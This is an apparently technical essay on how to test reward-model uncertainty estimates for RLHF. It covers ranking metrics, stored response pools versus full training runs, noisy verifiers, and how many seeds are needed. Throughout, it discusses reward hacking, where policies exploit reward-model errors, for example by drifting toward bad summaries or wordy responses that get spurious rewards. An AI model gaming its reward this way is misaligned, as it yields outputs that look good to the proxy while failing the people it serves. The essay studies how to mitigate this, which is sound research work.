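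Here $T$ and $F$ are the numbers of true and false predictions, $CT$ and $CF$ are how many of each are confident, and $\alpha$, set to 0.2, controls how much accuracy counts. If a method gets 80 of 100 pairs right and is confident about 40 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones, its score is $40/84 - 4/36 = 0.37$.

The study also measures calibration using the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. A similar measure for the bounds is how far the actual frequency falls outside them. Very wide bounds always do well on this measure, so readers need to consider it together with the number of confident predictions.

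No method was consistently best. BAY-LIN had the highest ranking score in most settings, but ENS-MLP beat it on UltraFeedback. The starting model had a large effect. BAY-LIN and ENS-MLP can't change the features they receive, and they improved a lot when those features came from a Skywork reward model. With a general Qwen3 model, they did worse than ENS-LoRA and MCD-DPO, which adapt the network itself. Gains diminished as models got larger, which the study attributes to overconfidence. The methods were similarly well calibrated in most settings, but ENS-MLP's bounds became much worse with the 32-billion-parameter model.

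These results support starting from a trained reward model, which most earlier work did not do. They are weaker evidence about the uncertainties, because the four methods also have different mean rewards, and the ranking score depends partly on accuracy, which comes from the mean. A method with no uncertainty would be confident about every pair. With 80 correct predictions, it would score $80/84 - 20/36 = 0.40$, more than the method in the example above. The study partly guards against this by rejecting poorly calibrated settings before ranking them. Setting $\alpha = 0$ is better for judging the uncertainty alone, because the method without uncertainty would then score 0 and the one in the example 0.30.

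The interval test may also underrate the linear head. It adds the uncertainties of the two responses, although part of each is about the prompt and cancels in the margin. Comparing the margin with $u_\Delta$ would avoid this. Tuning covered 27 hyperparameter combinations for ENS-MLP and MCD-DPO, but nine for the other two methods. BAY-LIN did best in most settings despite having only nine, so extra tuning doesn't explain its lead.

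The developers left out policy training "to disentangle the quality of uncertainty estimates from the confounding variables" of PPO and DPO. They argue that finding good estimates in isolation gives researchers a more reliable basis than expensive tests of the whole pipeline. They removed the second bracket of the decomposition by giving every method the same test pairs. Their ranking therefore applies to the responses in RewardBench, and only training runs can show whether it also holds for the responses a policy generates during optimisation.

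## What do full training runs add, and how many seeds do they need?

A full training run shows how a policy changes as it optimises a penalised reward, which a test on stored generations can't show directly. But training runs are expensive, and their results vary from seed to seed. With only a few runs per method, it is hard to tell whether one method is better or just had luckier seeds.

### Policies move away from the stored pool

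The main objection to stored generations is that training changes which responses matter. A policy moves towards responses that still score well after the penalty, and the stored pool may contain none of them. An uncertainty estimate that ranks the pool's responses well can then fail in training.

The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective shows how rare these responses can be at the start. Suppose one class of bad summaries has a total probability of one in ten million under the reference policy. Estimate A gives these summaries no penalty, and their reward is 1 point higher than that of ordinary summaries. With $\beta = 0.05$, optimisation multiplies their odds by $e^{1/0.05}$, or $e^{20}$:

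$$10^{-7} \times e^{20} \approx 48.5$$

At odds of 48.5 to 1, the bad summaries get 98% of the probability. If estimate B subtracts 0.5 from their reward, the factor is only $e^{10}$ and their share is 0.2%. A pool with 500 responses per prompt would contain a bad summary for about one prompt in 20,000. The two estimates could therefore get the same score on the pool, even though only A leads to a useless policy.

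Policies rarely reach the exact solution, but they move far from the starting policy. Best-of-n gives a KL divergence from that policy of about $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 8.4 when choosing from all 12,500 responses that Coste and colleagues stored for each prompt. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter policies to summarise Reddit posts. With an ordinary training method, the gold reward peaked at a divergence of around 100. Best-of-n would need about $10^{44}$ responses to reach that divergence. The comparison is rough, because a policy can also change in ways that hardly affect its reward.

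In the same experiment, the reward model became less reliable during training. Ono and colleagues measured how often the proxy and the gold model agreed on which of two current responses was better. Under ordinary training, agreement fell towards chance level, 50%, as the divergence grew. In one run, they retrained the reward model on the policy's new responses after every 100,000 samples. The final policy then beat the reference summaries 57.6% of the time, compared with an average of 21.0% without retraining. Much of the failure therefore came from responses that the original reward model had not learned to judge.

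### How far wider pools answer the objection

A team can answer part of this objection by storing responses from several policies and from early, middle and late checkpoints. After training, it can generate new responses from every final policy and score all the estimates on them.

Ono and colleagues made a partial check of this kind. They developed a measure of how easily a small change in the reward model would reverse its rating of a response. On the starting policy's responses, the measure predicted both the effect of random changes to the reward model's weights and the proxy's agreement with the gold model. They repeated the random-change test at later checkpoints, and the correlation stayed stable. This suggests the measure is robust, but a reward model can also have errors that small changes to its weights don't reveal. To test for those, they would have to repeat the gold-model comparison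 at the later checkpoints too.

Training a policy with estimate B can lead it to exploit weaknesses in B, and even a wider pool from a policy trained with A may not contain outputs that reveal those weaknesses. The team can use stored pools to narrow ten candidate estimates to two or three, but it still has to train a policy with each of those.

Experiments with noisy rewards show why a good offline score may not carry over to training. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write short Python programs, using verifiable rewards from unit tests rather than human preferences. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. The result, usually divided by the group's standard deviation, is the response's advantage. Training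 makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of the test results in four ways. All four have the same error rate and the same expected reward for a given program, so an offline accuracy test would not distinguish them. The trained policies did differ:

| What each error reverses | Runs | Best score of Qwen3 8B |
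|---|---|---|
| One test for every program in the group | 2 | 0.893 ± 0.003 |
| All tests for every program in the group | 6 | 0.891 ± 0.015 |
| All tests for one program | 2 | 0.864 ± 0.011 |
| One test for one program | 2 | 0.854 ± 0.013 |

The ± values here and below are standard deviations across runs. The score is the average share of tests passed, with a small deduction for badly formatted answers. It was 0.900 without noise.

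When an error reverses every result in a group, each reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and every advantage changes sign. If this happens with probability $p = 0.1$, the average advantage is $1 - 2p$, or 80%, of the correct one, so it still has the correct sign. An error that affects only one program can change its rank within the group, and dividing by the group's standard deviation then changes the other advantages too. Three of the four settings had only two runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the result is a good reason not to judge a reward by its error rate alone.

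Reward model ensembles that work in one setup may also fail in another. Coste and colleagues found that penalising disagreement between the reward models helped in both best-of-n and PPO. But when Ono and colleagues trained a policy with such a penalty, it beat the reference summaries only 6.1% of the time, compared with 15.7% for the SFT model it started from. Larger reward models didn't help. The two studies used different training algorithms, ensemble sizes and data, so their results don't contradict each other.

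### How recent studies test uncertainty in training

Some papers propose a training method but test only its uncertainty estimate. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to predict an interval for each reward. They widen or narrow the intervals on held-out data until 90% contain the true value. During GRPO training, responses with wide intervals would get smaller advantages.

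Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that their method reduces reward hacking and improves alignment, but they report results only on existing datasets. The methods they compared started from the same reward model and used output networks of the same size, and each was scored on the half of the test set it was most certain about. The new method explained 54.3%, 79.4% and 98.5% of the variation in rewards on the three datasets, compared with 52.7%, 77.0% and 95.5% for the best alternatives. Since every method chose its own half and made its own predictions, the scores depend on both the uncertainty estimates and the predicted rewards. The paper doesn't compare trained policies, so there are no policy seeds. Pan and colleagues leave tests of online RLHF to future work and acknowledge that a large shift in the responses could make the intervals unreliable.

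Their formula for the advantages also needs to be tested in a training run. In one of their examples, four responses have an average reward of 9 and a variance of about 44. A wordy response with a spurious reward of 20 gets an advantage of +1.66, while a good response with a reward of 8 gets −0.15. The method estimates the real variation in quality by subtracting the average noise variance from 44. If the wordy response alone has a noise variance above 176, the average over the four exceeds 44 and the estimate falls to almost 0. The formula then shrinks nearly every advantage in the group, including the good response's. This might be harmless if it is rare, but tests of the intervals can't show how often it happens or whether it slows learning.

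Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, compared ordinary PPO with their own version, which multiplies the KL penalty for each response by the variance of its reward. This keeps the policy closer to the reference policy where the reward is uncertain. They trained 80 policies with each method for each of seven combinations of a policy and a reward model.

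The best-controlled comparison used GPT-2 as the policy. Ten reward heads on one frozen network supplied the mean reward and its variance, and a separate, larger reward model scored the results. The KL coefficient was 0.2 for ordinary PPO and 0.05 for the new version, so that both moved about equally far from the reference policy. The variance averaged a little over 4 on benchmark responses, and $0.05 \times 4 = 0.2$, so the average penalty was similar and the two versions differed mainly in how the penalty varied between responses.

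The new version raised the average reward from 0.31 to 0.34, which wasn't a significant increase. But the variance between policies fell from 0.076 to 0.012, and the share of policies no better than the reference fell from 29% to 5%. Three seeds per method would have been too few to measure this reduction in risk reliably.

The other six combinations are weaker evidence because the same language model scored responses for both training and evaluation, so any bias in its scores would affect both. The model gave each response a range of plausible scores for aesthetic value. Training used a random score from the range, and evaluation used the midpoint of a range. Banerjee and colleagues report a significantly lower risk in all seven combinations, but in three of them the risks are close (24% against 29% in two, and 41% against 48% in the third). Recalculating the test with 80 policies per method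 gives p-values of about 0.2 for these, not the reported 0.03 to 0.04. Unless the original test used more data than the 80 policies, only four of the seven reductions are significant.

### Few runs with everything redrawn

Ono and colleagues took the opposite approach, with few runs but a new reward model for each seed. Their method, SignCert-PO, asks how much the reward model's final layer would have to change before a response's advantage changed sign. For a response with advantage $A_j$ and features $h_j$, the answer is

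$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average of the features in its group. Training multiplies the advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ sets how cautious the method is. For example, a response with an advantage of 2 at a distance of 4 from the average has $\Delta_j = 0.5$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, its weight is 0.6. At a distance of 20, $\Delta_j$ is 0.1 and the weight is −1, so training makes the response less likely even though its reward is above average.

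All methods used the same starting models, preference data and gold judge. They also shared a reward model, except where their design required different ones, as with the ensemble. The table shows how often each final policy beat the reference responses on three of the six tasks and models. Entries with a standard deviation come from three seeds.

| Method | Pythia 1B, summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | Qwen2.5 3B, instructions |
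|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model before training | 15.7 ± 0.2 | 27.3 ± 0.3 | 47.9 ± 0.6 |
| Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO | 21.0 ± 5.4 | 66.9 ± 3.1 | 42.3 ± 4.0 |
| UWO, an ensemble with a disagreement penalty | 6.1 ± 3.6 | 59.6 ± 5.3 | 46.9 (one run) |
| BSPO, which discourages unfamiliar responses | 40.4 ± 1.2 | 78.3 ± 0.7 | 43.8 (one run) |
| AdvPO, with uncertainty from a single reward model | 47.0 ± 2.6 | 58.1 ± 1.0 | 48.6 ± 0.9 |
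| SignCert-PO | 60.0 ± 2.0 | 66.0 ± 1.9 | 50.8 ± 3.4 |

With Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO leads AdvPO by 13 points. If the runs are independent, the standard error of that difference is 1.9 points, so the lead is clear even with three seeds. On the instruction task, the lead of 2.2 points, with a standard error of 2.0, is too small to rank the two methods. BSPO is clearly better on summaries with Qwen2.5 1.5B.

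Ono and colleagues also had two other judges score the Pythia 1B policies. The methods ranked in the same order, but SignCert-PO's win rate ranged from 43.7% to 78.5% depending on the judge. The team chose each method's settings by win rate on the evaluation prompts, so all the scores are probably somewhat too high. The number of settings tried also varied, from three for BSPO to six for SignCert-PO.

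The stopping point also has a large effect. With Pythia 1B, Dr.GRPO's average win rate was 21.0% at the end of training but 55.8% at its best point, while SignCert-PO reached 60.0% and 62.1%. SignCert-PO therefore leads by 39 points at the end, but by about 6 points if each run stops at its peak. In practice, a team has no gold judge to show when to stop, so a method that doesn't collapse is valuable. But researchers should decide in advance whether to compare final or best checkpoints, because the choice can greatly change how the same runs compare.

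### Why a shared seed doesn't keep rollouts matched

Researchers often train both methods with the same seeds to keep their runs comparable, but this works only for the first batch. Both policies start with the same weights, prompts and random numbers, so with deterministic software they generate the same responses. The methods then give these responses different rewards, so the policies differ after the first update.

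From then on, the same random number can select different tokens. Suppose policy A gives "know" a probability of 0.50 and policy B gives it 0.52. They choose different words if the random number falls between 0.50 and 0.52, which happens 2% of the time. If the chance is 2% at every token, the probability that a 53-token summary differs somewhere is

$$1 - 0.98^{53} \approx 0.66$$

Each policy then learns from its own responses, which moves the weights further apart.

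One study suggests that when different methods share a seed, little of that matching survives to the final scores. In *DataFlex-RL*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ways of selecting and weighting training data for GRPO with verifiable rewards in mathematics, logic and science. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with 13 configurations and the same 12 seeds for each, 156 runs in all. If a seed that is lucky for one method were also lucky for another, the methods' final scores would be correlated across seeds.

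For the eight selection and weighting methods, the correlations with the ordinary baseline, worked out from the published confidence intervals, range from about −0.6 to 0.5 and average close to 0. Individual correlations are imprecise with only 12 seeds, but the average gives no sign that sharing seeds reduces the noise in the comparison, so a team shouldn't assume that it does. Shared seeds still give both methods the same prompt order and stop a team from picking favourable seeds for its own method.

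### Four sources of variation

A difference between two trained policies can vary for several reasons, and each needs its own remedy:

| Source | What varies | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model training | Sample of preference pairs, data order, starting weights of the head | Train several reward models and use each for both methods |
| Policy training | Prompt order, sampled rollouts, rounding | Train several policies per method |
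| Response sampling | Responses that a finished policy happens to write in the test | Generate several responses per prompt |
| Prompt choice | Prompts in the test set | Use more prompts, and the same ones for both methods |

Suppose a team trains $R$ reward models and, for each one, $P$ policies per method. It tests every policy on the same $M$ prompts with $k$ responses each. If the sources are independent, the variance of the average difference between the methods is approximately

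$$\frac{s_R^2}{R} + \frac{s_P^2}{RP} + \frac{s_S^2}{RPMk} + \frac{s_Q^2}{M}$$

where $s_R$, $s_P$, $s_S$ and $s_Q$ are the standard deviations of the difference due to reward models, policy training, response sampling and prompts. More policies reduce the second and third terms but leave the first and the last unchanged.

Take $s_R = 2$ points and policies whose scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.5, so that $s_P^2 = 2 \times 1.5^2 = 4.5$. Leaving the last two terms aside, a team that can afford 12 policies per method could use them as follows:

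| Reward models | Policies per method on each | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2.09 points |
| 3 | 4 | 1.31 points |
| 12 | 1 | 0.84 points |

The number of policies is the same in each row, but the result is much more precise with 12 reward models. This matters especially for uncertainty estimates, which are meant to protect a policy against the errors of whichever reward model it is trained on. In the GPT-2 experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, all 160 policies trained on the same ensemble, so the spread reflects policy training and response sampling. The theory behind their method concerns random errors in the reward model, and testing it directly would require many ensembles. Ono and colleagues redraw the SFT model, the preference data, the reward model and the policy with each seed. Their standard deviations cover all four sources, but we can't tell from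 three seeds which one matters most.

### Paired prompts

Testing both policies on the same prompts reduces noise, as it does for uncertainty estimates. If the scores of A and B on a prompt have standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$ and a correlation of $\rho$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho\, s_A s_B$$

Suppose A beats the reference response on 60% of 2,000 prompts and B on 57% of the same prompts. A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, so the standard deviations are 0.490 and 0.495. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the variance of the per-prompt difference is 0.243 and the standard error over 2,000 prompts is 1.10 percentage points, which makes the 3-point lead 2.7 standard errors. With separate sets of 2,000 prompts, the standard error would be 1.56 points and the lead would be 1.9 standard errors.

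This calculation can show that one finished policy is better than another, but not that the method behind it is better, because training with another seed might reverse the order. Testing the same two policies on 20,000 prompts wouldn't rule that out.

The kind of prompts can matter more than their number. Liang and colleagues ranked the same nine trained configurations of an instruction-tuned model twice, first by their average on 12 benchmarks and then by their average on six benchmarks with a lot of mathematics and no logic puzzles. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.33. Changing the weights of the 12 benchmarks without dropping any changed the ranking much less.

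### From a standard deviation to a number of seeds

If both methods have a standard deviation of $s$ between seeds, $n$ independent runs of each give the difference a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{n} + \frac{s^2}{n}} = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the results are as follows:

| Seeds per method | Standard error of the difference | 95% confidence interval |
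|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.22 points | ± 3.4 points |
| 6 | 0.87 points | ± 1.9 points |
| 12 | 0.61 points | ± 1.3 points |
| 36 | 0.35 points | ± 0.7 points |

As seeds are added, the interval at first shrinks faster than the standard error, because a standard deviation $s$ estimated from three runs is unreliable. Detecting a true difference of $\delta$ with 80% probability takes roughly $16\,(s/\delta)^2$ seeds per method. With $s = 1.5$, that means 36 seeds for a difference of 1 point, nine for 2 points and four for 3 points, though the formula gives slightly too few seeds when the number is small.

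Measured standard deviations differ a lot between tasks and methods, so a team should estimate its own from a few pilot runs. The table's values for Liang and colleagues are calculated from their confidence intervals.

| Study | Source of the reward | Seeds per method | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ono and colleagues | Reward model trained on preferences simulated by a gold model | 3, or 1 for some entries | 0.7 to 7.0 points of win rate |
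| Liang and colleagues | Verifiable answers | 12 in the main experiment | 0.7 to 1.5 points of accuracy, and 4.0 for one method |
| Plesner and colleagues | Verifiable unit tests | 1 to 6 | 0.6 to 2.5 points at the final checkpoint |

None of these studies used preferences collected from people. The two with verifiable rewards have no reward model to retrain, so they leave out one source of variation in RLHF. Their standard deviations are useful as examples, but not as a basis for planning a preference-based experiment.

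Liang and colleagues also show how a ranking can change as seeds are added. After three seeds, the best of their four selection methods was the one that keeps the half of the responses with the largest advantages. After 12 seeds, it had fallen below the baseline (49.4% vs. 49.8%). None of the eight selection and weighting methods differed significantly from the baseline. The experiment could detect large effects, since ordinary GRPO improved the untrained model by 7.8 points (95% interval 7.3 to 8.3).

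Early leaders often score lower in later runs because picking the best of several methods favours lucky ones. Suppose eight methods are equally good and each has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between seeds. The highest of the eight averages will lie about 1.2 points above the true value with three seeds, and still 0.6 points above it with 12. A team can avoid this bias by choosing the best method on one set of seeds and measuring it on new ones.

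A non-significant difference doesn't show that two methods are equally good. In the study by Plesner and colleagues, reversing all the results in 20% of groups lowered the average score by less than 1 point, but the 95% interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. To claim that noise lowers the score by less than 1 point, they would need an interval that excludes larger losses. They acknowledge this and note that their intervals apply to one fixed set of 90 validation problems.

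Claims about stability need more seeds than claims about averages. A standard deviation of 2 points measured with three runs is compatible with a true value from 1 to about 13 points, assuming normally distributed scores. With 80 runs, the range is 1.7 to 2.4. Occasional failures are also easy to miss with few seeds. If training collapses in a quarter of all runs, the chance of seeing no collapse is 42% with three seeds and 3% with 12. Huang and colleagues trained four 1B policies and two failed, so such rates are realistic for small models. A paper should therefore report every run and not only the mean.

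One run in the study by Plesner and colleagues takes about 64 GPU-hours on H100s, so two methods with 12 seeds each would need 1,536 GPU-hours, and ten methods would need 7,680. If a team first tests ten uncertainty estimates on stored generations and trains policies only with the best two, it can use the saved GPU-hours for more seeds. The training runs should also include a baseline without any uncertainty penalty, because both estimates could be useless in training.
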